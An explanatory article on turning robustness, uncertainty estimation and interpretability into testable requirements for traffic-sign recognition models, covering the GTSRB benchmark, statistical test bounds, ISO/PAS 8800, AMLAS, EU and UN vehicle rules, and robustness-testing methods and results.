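# Robustness, uncertainty estimation and interpretability as testable requirements on machine-learning perception

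## What a traffic sign recogniser outputs and what it means to require a property of it

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the task of finding traffic signs in camera images and identifying their type. Driver assistance systems use it to show the current speed limit on the dashboard, and automated vehicles need it to determine when to slow down or stop. The recogniser is a perception model, a trained neural network that turns sensor data, here camera images, into statements about the surroundings. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels people gave to a large set of example images, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

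Safety engineers therefore have no list of rules to inspect. They can measure how often the model is right on images outside its training data, and good models are right more than 99% of the time. Besides accuracy, they look for robustness, sound uncertainty estimates and interpretability. Each is a property, a characteristic of the model's outputs that can be stated precisely enough to measure or prove. A property becomes a requirement once engineers specify a metric, a threshold and the conditions under which it must hold.

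### From camera frame to speed control

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a typical traffic sign recognition (TSR) system. A single high-definition frame contains more than six million numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Software evens out the light, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image. A detector then draws rectangles (bounding boxes) around possible signs, and a classifier assigns a type to the contents of each box. Some networks return boxes and types together, but detection and classification can still fail separately.

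One classifier from a 2011 competition, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, document in detail, scaled each cropped sign to 48 by 48 pixels and passed it through eight layers of computation. The last layer had 43 outputs, one for each type of sign. Such outputs start as class scores, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into positive values that add up to one. For K classes with scores z₁ to z_K, the value for class i is

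$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only three types of sign and produces the scores 4, 2 and 1. The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling all three scores.

| Class | Score z | e^z | Softmax value | Softmax value with doubled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 4 | 54.60 | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit 80 | 2 | 7.39 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
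| Stop | 1 | 2.72 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The answer is "speed limit 30" in both cases, so the model's accuracy is the same, but its apparent confidence rises from 84% to 98%. The formula does not tie this percentage to the actual chance of being right. The values also add up to 100% whatever the box contains, so a classifier with no class for "something else" divides the full 100% among its three signs even when the box shows a tree.

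A vehicle rarely has to act on a single frame. At 50 km/h a car needs 5.8 seconds to cover the last 80 metres before a sign, and a camera running at 25 frames per second captures about 144 frames in that time. The recogniser's result for each frame updates an entry in a database of tracked objects, which also receives data from other sensors. A decision component reads the database and changes the displayed speed limit or operates the brakes.

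Errors at different stages have different consequences. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If the classifier confuses two speed limits, the car drives at the wrong speed. It can also be dangerous to identify a sign correctly but get its location wrong. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a sign that applies only to the exit.

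### The German benchmark and the road

Much of the published evidence on TSR comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) lists among the most widely used collections of real sign images. Stallkamp and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded in Germany in March, October and November 2010. Driving past one sign produced a sequence, or track, of roughly 5 to 250 images. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images and sign types with fewer than nine tracks, which left 43 of the 70 sign types. They then took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) used a version with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.

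The best entry in the 2011 competition, a committee of several neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. Human test subjects averaged 98.84%, and the best of them reached 99.22%. The top entry on the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the benchmark, stands at 99.71%, so there is little room left for improvement.

How well such a score reflects performance on the road depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, light and region for which engineers design it. GTSRB is a limited sample of an ODD such as "German roads, day and night, all year", because it has no images from night or summer. It has 43 sign types, against 211 in *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a newer set of computer-generated images, and the rule about nine tracks removed the signs that drivers rarely see.

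The GTSRB format is also easier than driving because every image is a crop of one sign with a narrow border, so a classifier never has to find the sign or reject an advertising board. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's companion set, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, does include that task, with 900 full images containing zero to six signs each.

Even a much better sample would become outdated. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, mention cameras that change with age, and electric scooters, which appeared on the streets after many datasets were completed and which a detector would probably label as pedestrians.

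### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy weights every error equally. On GTSRB, reading a 30 limit as an 80 limit lowers accuracy no more than mixing up two warning signs. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) similarly criticise common pedestrian detection metrics for treating a person 500 metres away like a person directly in front of the car.

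The average also does not show how errors cluster. A single right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning committee's errors in 2011. The sun had washed out the yellow centre in about half of the images of this sign, and the committee misclassified those images, although people find this type of sign easy to recognise by its shape.

Berghoff and colleagues deliberately looked for such weaknesses by altering the test images for a network with 99.0% accuracy on GTSRB. The network performed fairly well when they made a whole image brighter or darker. It was much more brittle when some parts grew brighter and others darker, as happens when light falls unevenly on a sign, and it had very little resistance to stickers on the sign. Neither weakness was apparent from the 99.0% accuracy. The researchers expect carmakers' models, trained with far larger resources, to do better on average. Robustness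 means that the output stays correct under a stated set of changes to the input.

The confidence percentage that comes with the answer can also be wrong. Willers and colleagues report that networks with softmax outputs and the usual training objective tend to be overconfident. Those that use rectified linear units, a very common component, can even give arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from anything in the training data. Such a network could therefore label a sign type missing from the training set "speed limit 80" with 99% confidence. A sound uncertainty estimate gives the correct probability that each output is wrong. The vehicle could use this number to decide when to rely more on another sensor or hand control back to the driver. Testing the estimate includes checking its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct outputs.

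The model may also be right for a bad reason. Networks learn correlations between pixels and labels, as Willers and colleagues stress, and do not understand what a sign is for. A network could learn misleading correlations from GTSRB, because the crops include some background and the images of a sign type may come from as few as nine physical signs. If most of those nine stood in front of trees, the network could learn to rely on the trees as well as the sign. Its accuracy would stay high on test images from similar roads but fall when the car reached a town. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why the model gave an output.

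### From a weakness in the model to a hazard

In each of these failures, the camera works and the software runs as written, but the output is wrong. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers this situation, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on it. In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system that has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The component then produces a wrong output (an "output insufficiency"), which may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

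Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a sign that orders drivers to stop but resembles nothing in the training data. The network's inability to handle such signs is harmless until the car meets one. Then the network fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also orders a stop, its output is wrong but the car still stops. The trigger can also be deliberate, such as a printed patch designed to make the network overlook a stop sign.

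The chain can be broken in several places, which is useful for testing. Engineers can use robustness tests to search for triggering conditions before the car is on the road. An uncertainty estimate can stop a wrong output from becoming a wrong manoeuvre, provided the rest of the vehicle reacts to the estimate. Explanations of the model's outputs may help engineers find the dormant weakness, which a list of failed test images does not identify.

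### Turning a wish into a requirement

No test result could settle whether a car meets the requirement "The car must obey stop signs". Paterson and colleagues derive testable requirements from it in several steps. They begin with the number of missed stop signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on those miles gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision logic determine how many frames per sign the detector must get right, and the car's speed and its braking on a poor surface determine the distance within which the detector must work. In their example, the detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres. The chance of reporting a stop sign where there is none must stay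 below 1% per frame, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The requirement should also state whether the 95% is counted over frames or over signs. If engineers pool the frames of all signs, a detector can satisfy the 95% while missing one sign in twenty completely, which could kill someone. It would get the same score as a detector that misses one frame in twenty of every sign, which hardly matters.

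Paterson and colleagues then translate their three demands into one score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, and they acknowledge that someone has to show that reaching it satisfies the original demands. The model must also reach this score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. With three or four levels for each, there are 1,728 combinations, so a test on a few signs photographed on one wet afternoon covers very little of the requirement.

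Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this refinement of safety goals into measurable properties and target values non-trivial, which seems an understatement. The resulting requirement has a simple enough form, though. The example below, for a stop sign in rain, uses invented numbers; a real threshold would have to come from an analysis of the vehicle.

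| Part | Stop sign in rain |
|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to rain: the model still recognises a stop sign that it recognises in dry weather |
| Metric | Share of these stop signs that the model misses or misnames in rain |
| Threshold | Below 0.5%, at 99% confidence |
| Conditions | German roads, daylight, light to moderate rain, sign at most 80 metres ahead and at most 10% covered |
| Test | One frame in rain of each of 1,000 different stop signs, drawn at random from those that the model recognises in dry weather |
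| Verdict | Pass if the model recognises all 1,000, otherwise fail |

### What an error-free test proves

The verdict permits no errors in 1,000, although the threshold in the table would seem to permit up to four. This is because the test covers only a sample, and a model can by chance make fewer errors on a sample than its true error rate would predict. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found in experiments that single measured values of common metrics tend to overestimate a model's performance. The verdict therefore uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate, calculated from the binomial distribution.

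Let p be the model's unknown chance of error on each case, and let the cases be independent. The chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 1,000 cases without an error with a probability of 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. That is possible but unlikely. The upper bound at 99% confidence is the error rate at which a flawless result would have a probability of exactly 1%:

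$$(1-p_{\text{upper}})^n = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For n = 1,000 this gives about 0.46%, just under the threshold. If the model makes k errors, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 1%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_{\text{upper}}^{\,i}\,(1-p_{\text{upper}})^{n-i} = 0.01$$

One error in 1,000 already raises the bound to about 0.66%, and the model fails. Engineers who want to tolerate one error can plan a test of about 1,330 signs from the start. The 99% describes the method, which over many repetitions would give a bound below the true error rate at most 1% of the time. Demonstrating small error rates this way requires large tests. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million independent cases without an error.

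Video frames violate the assumption of independence. Successive frames show the same sign under the same light, often in nearly identical images, so a model that fails on one will probably fail on the next, as happened with the washed-out right-of-way sign. A thousand frames of one stop sign are closer to one independent case than to a thousand. The 12,630 test images of GTSRB, at 30 per track, show only 421 physical signs. If a model classified every image correctly, the formula would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.04% if each image counted as an independent case and 1.1% if each sign did, so counting signs is the safe choice.

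Separate signs can also depend on each other when they stand on the same street and the car passes them in the same weather. This dependence can inflate a test score if near-copies of the training images end up in the test set. Stallkamp and colleagues put all images of a given sign in either the training set or the test set. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019), which presents a dataset with 200 sign categories, went further by grouping images taken within 50 metres of each other and assigning each whole group to training or testing.

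The formula also assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases on the road. Abrecht and colleagues consider even an approximately random sample of traffic scenes very difficult to obtain, because rare events make up too much of driving to neglect. The 0.46% for the stop sign in rain therefore holds for the kinds of signs and rain that the engineers sampled.

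## How standards and laws word the three requirements

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the University of York have each published a method for deriving requirements like the one for a stop sign in rain. Both methods are voluntary and leave the threshold to the manufacturer. EU and UN law determines which vehicles may go on sale, and EU law sets a pass mark for one sign-reading function, intelligent speed assistance. Robustness appears in most of these texts, interpretability in some, and a numerical uncertainty estimate in hardly any.

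### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It sets no maximum error rates for models. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each manufacturer has to build its own assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough.

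*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to stop signs. Engineers must trace each detailed requirement back to its origin, such as a safety requirement on the AI system or a possible cause of wrong outputs, and justify why the detailed requirements are sufficient. If the model meets them in only part of its input space, for example in daylight but not at night, the engineers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team could then restrict the function to daylight.

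The chapter on deriving requirements has separate parts on managing uncertainty, on restricting output insufficiencies (wrong outputs) and on metrics and thresholds. "Uncertainty" has a wide meaning in this field. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), drawing on Burton and Herd, includes gaps in what engineers know about the road, the limits of sensors and the complexity of the system. Collecting images of snow-covered signs reduces uncertainty in this sense, but may not make the model's stated confidence more reliable. A requirement on an uncertainty estimate would have to apply to the stated confidence, for instance that outputs with a stated confidence of 99% are correct at least 99% of the time.

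The rules on verification are more concrete. Engineers must test the model alone and as part of the larger system, and every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria. They should derive the cases with established software methods. For rain, this could mean testing each level, testing at the edge of the permitted range, and adding cases that experience suggests, such as a drop on the lens. The evidence must also support confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, which is a much more open-ended requirement.

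In Hawkins's example, the selected model keeps the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is a setting for altering images, not a visibility in metres, so someone still has to show what kind of fog it represents. His requirement on false alarms can be read in two ways. Where there is no stop sign, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that the model must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, which is how Paterson and colleagues word it. But an engineer could also read it as banning only false alarms with a stated confidence above 99%, in which case a model that raised a false alarm in every frame at 90% confidence would pass.

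Nolte and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for requiring traceability from the safety of the vehicle down to the AI model without giving specific guidance on how to establish it. The standard presupposes that someone has already analysed the vehicle and written the system-level requirements. The manufacturer must therefore work out the hardest step, which is getting from "few missed stop signs per 1,000 miles" to a score for a neural network.

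ISO cannot compel anyone to follow ISO/PAS 8800, but the document can still matter in law. Nolte and colleagues point out that product-compliance laws typically require development in line with the state of the art, which standards help to define. A manufacturer that ignores ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore have to explain why its own method is as good.

### The revision under way

ISO lists the 2024 edition as "to be revised". On 3 March 2026, it recorded a proposal for the planned successor, Part 2 of a series on AI safety in road vehicles. On 16 March, it abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (stage code 00.98), a proposal for another Publicly Available Specification. The timing suggests that ISO dropped that format but kept the project.

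The entries of 7 October 2026 support this reading. On that date ISO registered Part 1 (definitions and concepts) and Part 2 (general requirements) of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as projects for full International Standards. Both are at an early stage, so the 2024 edition remains the published text. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts are to add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. Detailed rules on neural-network robustness would therefore belong in a later part.

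The committee also began two technical reports in June 2026. One is titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and the other covers applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. ISO technical reports contain information rather than requirements, so neither is likely to set a threshold.

### AMLAS and the meaning of robustness

Paterson and colleagues derived their stop-sign requirements using the York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS has six stages, from defining the model's task to putting the model into the vehicle. Each stage contributes part of the safety case, which is the argument and evidence that a system is safe.

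AMLAS calls for requirements on at least performance and robustness. It defines a robust model as one that performs well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. Experts make "resemble" measurable by listing features such as rain, glare and damage, with a range for each. ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI definitions from the general AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, unless they conflict with safety terms. That vocabulary defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". No test can establish this, and even human drivers cannot read a sign under half a metre of snow. The AMLAS definition is weaker but testable. Mathematical proofs of robustness, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, also need a stated set of changes to the input.

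Under AMLAS, engineers also check that the requirements are adequate, usually through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, they build a system that only just meets the requirements and observe what happens. For the stop sign, they could simulate a detector that misses 5% of frames and count how often the car fails to stop. They would have to run it both with misses scattered at random and with misses concentrated on a few signs, because a limit on the miss rate across pooled frames permits either.

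The AMLAS minimum does not include uncertainty estimates. Engineers can add other kinds of requirement, but Paterson and colleagues limit the method to those that affect operational safety. Under AMLAS, interpretability is a "soft constraint". It may greatly affect whether people accept a system, but it counts as a safety requirement only if engineers can link it clearly to a safety outcome.

### Guidance on explainability

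*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) is also voluntary. It describes methods for achieving the explainability objectives of different groups, including academia, industry and policy makers. It starts from these groups because their needs differ. An engineer may want to know which pixels changed a classifier's answer, an accident investigator why the car did not brake, and a driver only whether to trust the displayed speed limit. The document describes methods but does not set a level of understanding that a model must provide to any of them. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a property of the system, the ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand.

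*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for developers and auditors, led by the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. It places robustness and uncertainty under reliability, each with its own risk analysis, criteria and measures. Transparency is a separate dimension, with one part for users and affected persons and another for experts. An auditor who follows the catalogue has to consider uncertainty explicitly, whereas an engineer could complete the AMLAS minimum without considering it. Other audit schemes are specific to vehicles, such as the 50 requirements by the supplier ZF, the testing company TÜViT and the German Federal Office for Information Security.

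### How far the AI Act reaches into vehicles

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. They must withstand attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

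Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers, the people or organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Neither article sets a number or requires an uncertainty estimate for each output. If the instructions gave an overall accuracy of 99%, deployers could not tell from that figure which sign the model was about to misread.

Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly to the sign recogniser in a car. Cars need type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The Act lists the EU's type-approval laws in a separate part of an annex, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by those laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

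For the same reason, the 2026 change of dates has little direct effect on carmakers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 15 do not begin to apply directly to a car's sign recogniser on either date.

Even the indirect route depends on what counts as a safety component. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) examined the definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. That definition includes a perception model. EU machinery law, however, reserves the term for parts the product can function without, such as an emergency stop. An automated car cannot drive without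 perception, so its perception model would fall outside this narrower definition. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want lawmakers to define clearly which AI systems in a vehicle count as safety components.

### The speed assistance test and the UN rules

EU law requires intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system warns drivers who exceed the speed limit, and they can override it or switch it off. It may take the limit from road signs, a digital map or both. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 sets the tests, which include a drive on public roads. The system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven.

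This pass mark applies to the speed limit the whole system determines, so a good map can compensate for a poor camera. It also weights errors by distance. On a 400 km drive, missing a 30 km/h sign that applies for 300 metres outside a school lowers the score by 0.075 percentage points, while missing a motorway sign that applies for ten kilometres lowers it by 2.5 points. The error outside the school may nevertheless be far more dangerous. The low threshold is easier to defend for a system that only advises a driver than for a car that drives itself, but a pass is little evidence that the same camera would be good enough for automated driving.

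Rules for automated driving rely less on fixed tests than conventional vehicle regulations do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that conventional regulations define a few test conditions with pass criteria, and that a manufacturer can tune a system to the standard test objects. Newer rules, such as the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems, set requirements across a range of operating conditions and do not limit the possible test cases. Authorities can also retest production vehicles against these requirements.

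UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark for avoiding collisions. Manufacturers must have strategies for conditions that shorten the range of the sensors. The car may, for example, refuse to activate the system, slow down or hand control back to the driver. This robustness requirement applies to the vehicle, so a car with a weak perception model can meet it if the car detects the weakness in time. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, which its vehicle forum scheduled for adoption in June 2026, combines tests, a safety case and monitoring on the road with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

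The table compares the wording of the main texts.

| Text | Robustness | Uncertainty | Interpretability | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, with definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 | Performance maintained under any circumstances | Requirements to manage uncertainty in a wide sense | System can express the important factors behind a result | Voluntary |
| AMLAS | Good performance on inputs different from, but similar to, the training data | Not in the minimum set | Only if linked to a safety outcome | Voluntary |
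| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | Methods for the objectives of different groups | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | As resilient as possible to errors, faults and attacks | Overall accuracy declared, no estimate per output | Deployers can interpret the output | Binding, but only indirect for vehicles |
| EU speed assistance test | Correct limit for 90% of the distance on a public road drive | None | None | Binding for new cars |
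| UN Regulation No. 157 | Vehicle copes with conditions that shorten sensor range | No estimate per output | No explanation per output | Binding for approvals under it |

### Whether interpretability should be a requirement in itself

AMLAS treats interpretability only as a means to safety, while Article 13 of the AI Act requires something close to it in its own right. The case for an independent requirement starts with the limits of testing. Nolte and colleagues describe large neural networks as black boxes in practice, which means engineers cannot inspect their structure as they would a conventional system's. Normally, careful design gives engineers good reason to expect a system to be safe before they test it, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. With a neural network they have less reason to expect safety, so the safety argument depends more on the tests, and demonstrating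 a very low error rate takes millions of independent cases.

Evidence that the model recognises a stop sign by its shape and lettering, and not by the trees behind it, would partly explain its test results. It would also help assess whether the model will work in towns and landscapes absent from the test set. After a crash, investigators cannot learn from an error rate why the car missed a particular sign.

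Opponents can reply that understanding does not prevent accidents by itself. A recogniser that reads every sign correctly is safe even if nobody knows how it works, and clear explanations do not make up for a missed stop sign. A driver also cannot study a heat map in the few seconds before the car reaches the sign. A requirement needs a metric and a threshold, but how well people understand an output varies from person to person. A manufacturer might also satisfy a duty to explain with convincing pictures that do not reflect what the model used.

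Trying to make the requirement measurable tends to strengthen this objection. Suppose engineers require the model to decide from the sign and not from the background. They could test this by pasting each sign onto different backgrounds and requiring that the answer change in fewer than 0.5% of cases, a threshold invented for this example. That is a robustness requirement, and engineers can test it without explaining any output.

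But someone first had to suspect the background. Engineers could vary countless other features, and explanations can help them choose which to test. For a sign recogniser, interpretability is therefore more convincing as a duty on the developers than as a property with its own threshold. They could be required to examine explanations for a sample of right and wrong answers and to turn every suspected shortcut into a robustness test. A separate interpretability requirement makes more sense where a person must judge a single output before acting on it, as a doctor does with a suspicious area a model has marked on an X-ray. The doctor's understanding then directly affects whether the patient gets the right treatment.

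## Testing robustness to weather, wear and camera faults

A robustness test starts with an image of a sign that the model classifies correctly. Engineers alter the image without changing the sign's meaning and check whether the model still classifies it correctly. The alterations imitate weather such as rain and fog, wear such as dirt and faded paint, and camera faults such as noise and blur. Changes like these, which arise without intent, are called corruptions. Engineers must decide which changes to allow, how to search among them and how to combine thousands of answers into one score. Each decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

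### The set of allowed changes

Let x be an image, y its correct label, f(x) the model's answer and S(x) the set of changed images that the engineers allow. The model is robust at x if

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

The set S(x) might contain all rotations of the image by up to 15 degrees, or all versions with a certain amount of blur. It should exclude changes that destroy the information needed for a correct answer, such as a sticker over the first digit of a speed limit, because no model could be expected to answer correctly without it.

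Many studies limit S(x) by the size of the change in the pixels. An image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. If δ is the list of differences between x′ and x, three common measures of its size, called norms, are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of changed pixels}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A limit on L0 lets a few pixels change completely, and a limit on L∞ lets every pixel change slightly. L2 combines the number of changes with their size. The table gives all three for a 32-by-32-pixel image.

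| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image brighter by 8 | 1,024 | 443 | 8 |
| One dead pixel, from black to white | 1 | 442 | 255 |
| Sticker of 8 by 8 pixels, each value changed by 150 | 64 | 2,078 | 150 |

The brighter image and the dead pixel are almost equally large changes under the L2 norm, although they have different causes and a model may cope with only one of them. Pixel norms also measure many everyday changes poorly. Turning a sign by five degrees is a large change under all three norms because the sign's edges move onto neighbouring pixels, yet a driver would hardly notice it. Tests for corruptions therefore usually define S(x) by physical settings, such as angle, blur length or rain density.

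### Three scores for the same answers

Berghoff and colleagues use the robustness score, which is the share of correctly classified test images that stay correctly classified under every change tested. A single failure among a thousand altered versions of an image makes that image non-robust. Average accuracy on corrupted images instead counts each version separately.

Mean corruption error is a third option. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced it in 2019 with a benchmark of 15 simulated corruptions, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption c, it divides the model's error rates E, summed over the severities s, by those of a fixed reference model (originally AlexNet, a network from 2012), and then averages over all C corruptions:

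$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

Lower values are better, and 100% means as many errors as the reference model on average.

In an invented example, three models classify the same ten images correctly in good conditions. Engineers then test the models on versions of each image with rain, blur and fog, using one severity for each condition. The reference model misclassifies five images with rain, two with blur and one with fog.

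| Model | Images wrong in rain | Images wrong with blur | Images wrong in fog | Average accuracy | Robustness score | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% | 113% |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 80% | 40% | 113% |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | none | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Every model gives 24 correct answers out of 30. Model A always fails on the same two signs, while Model B's errors are spread over six, so B's robustness score is half of A's. A and B have the same mean corruption error. Model C does better on this measure because most of its errors occur in rain, where the reference model is also weak. If the reference model had made one error in rain and five in fog, C would have scored 167% and ranked last.

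Average accuracy better predicts how often a car will misread a sign, provided the mix of weather in the test matches that on the road. The robustness score is stricter and suits lasting changes, such as a sticker that may stay on a sign for years. If the sticker causes one car to misread the sign, it may do the same to every passing car with that model. The robustness score excludes images that the model misreads from the start, so a model with 50% accuracy could still have a robustness score of 100%. Engineers therefore need to report accuracy beside it.

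### Searching for a change that causes an error

S(x) usually contains far too many images to test them all, so one option is to test a grid of them. Rotations from −15 to +15 degrees in one-degree steps, nine sizes, and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction already give 31 × 9 × 49 = 13,671 versions of each image, or about 173 million for the 12,630 test images of the German benchmark GTSRB. A grid can also miss failures between its points, such as one at 7.5 degrees if it only includes 7 and 8.

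Random sampling works better when many settings vary at once, but it tends to miss rare failures. If 1% of the allowed changes cause an error, the probability that 100 random tries miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 300 tries, the probability falls to 5%.

A gradient search uses the network's internal calculations to find which small change, such as a slightly larger angle, would push the answer towards an error. It makes that change and repeats the calculation. This can find narrow regions of failure in few tries, but it can also get stuck. Attackers use the same technique on individual pixels.

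Whichever method engineers choose, a single failure proves that the model is not robust at that image, but finding no failures proves nothing about the changes they didn't test. A measured robustness score is therefore an upper limit on the score for the full set of changes, and a more thorough search can lower this score but not raise it. Two models are comparable only if engineers searched equally hard for failures in both. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, puts such choices into a written protocol before testing begins. The protocol covers data ranges and edge cases, and is based on robustness goals and metrics that the engineers have already stated. This makes it harder to pick a convenient search after seeing the results.

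### Testing without new labels

Someone normally has to label every test image, which is expensive for millions of frames from the road. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between the model's outputs for an original image and an altered copy. If engineers add light rain to an image, the model should still report the same type of sign. Some alterations should change the output, such as mirroring a "turn left" sign, which should then be read as "turn right". When the two outputs violate the expected relation, at least one of them is wrong.

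The relation has to be true for the sign being tested. Berghoff and colleagues tested mirror images only for signs that keep their type when mirrored. Mirroring an arrow can change the sign's type, so the test would have counted a correct answer as an error.

The method cannot detect a consistent mistake, so a model that reads an 80 limit as a 30 limit in both dry and wet weather passes. *Synset Signset Germany*, which presents a computer-generated set of sign images, adapts an existing robustness test for this or a similar reason. The original test compares the answers before and after a change, while the adapted test compares the answer with the true label. The adapted test certifies a level of robustness at a chosen confidence. For a network trained on GTSRB, this level fell from 0.90 without motion blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. The 0.90 figure could not have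 been measured without labels, because the images without blur provide no before-and-after answers to compare.

### Two sign classifiers under test

BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, first examined in 2020 how well one can test the reliability of AI systems in varying environmental conditions. Berghoff and colleagues, from BSI and the Zurich company LatticeFlow, published the main results for traffic signs in 2021. They trained two networks on GTSRB. The "pre-trained" model had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It took images of 299 by 299 pixels and reached 99.0% accuracy. The smaller "self-trained" model started from scratch, took images of 32 by 32 pixels and reached 97.4%.

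The researchers tested four general families of change:

- noise, such as random variation in every pixel;
- changes to individual pixels, limited by the L0 or L∞ norm;
- geometric changes, including rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and blur;
- colour changes, including brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

They added two changes closer to real road conditions: uneven lighting, which they call adaptive brightness, and a single sticker on the sign in varying positions, sizes and orientations. The table shows the robustness scores.

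| Change | Self-trained (97.4% accuracy) | Pre-trained (99.0% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, whole image | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A few pixels changed freely (L0) | 61.3% | 96.8% |
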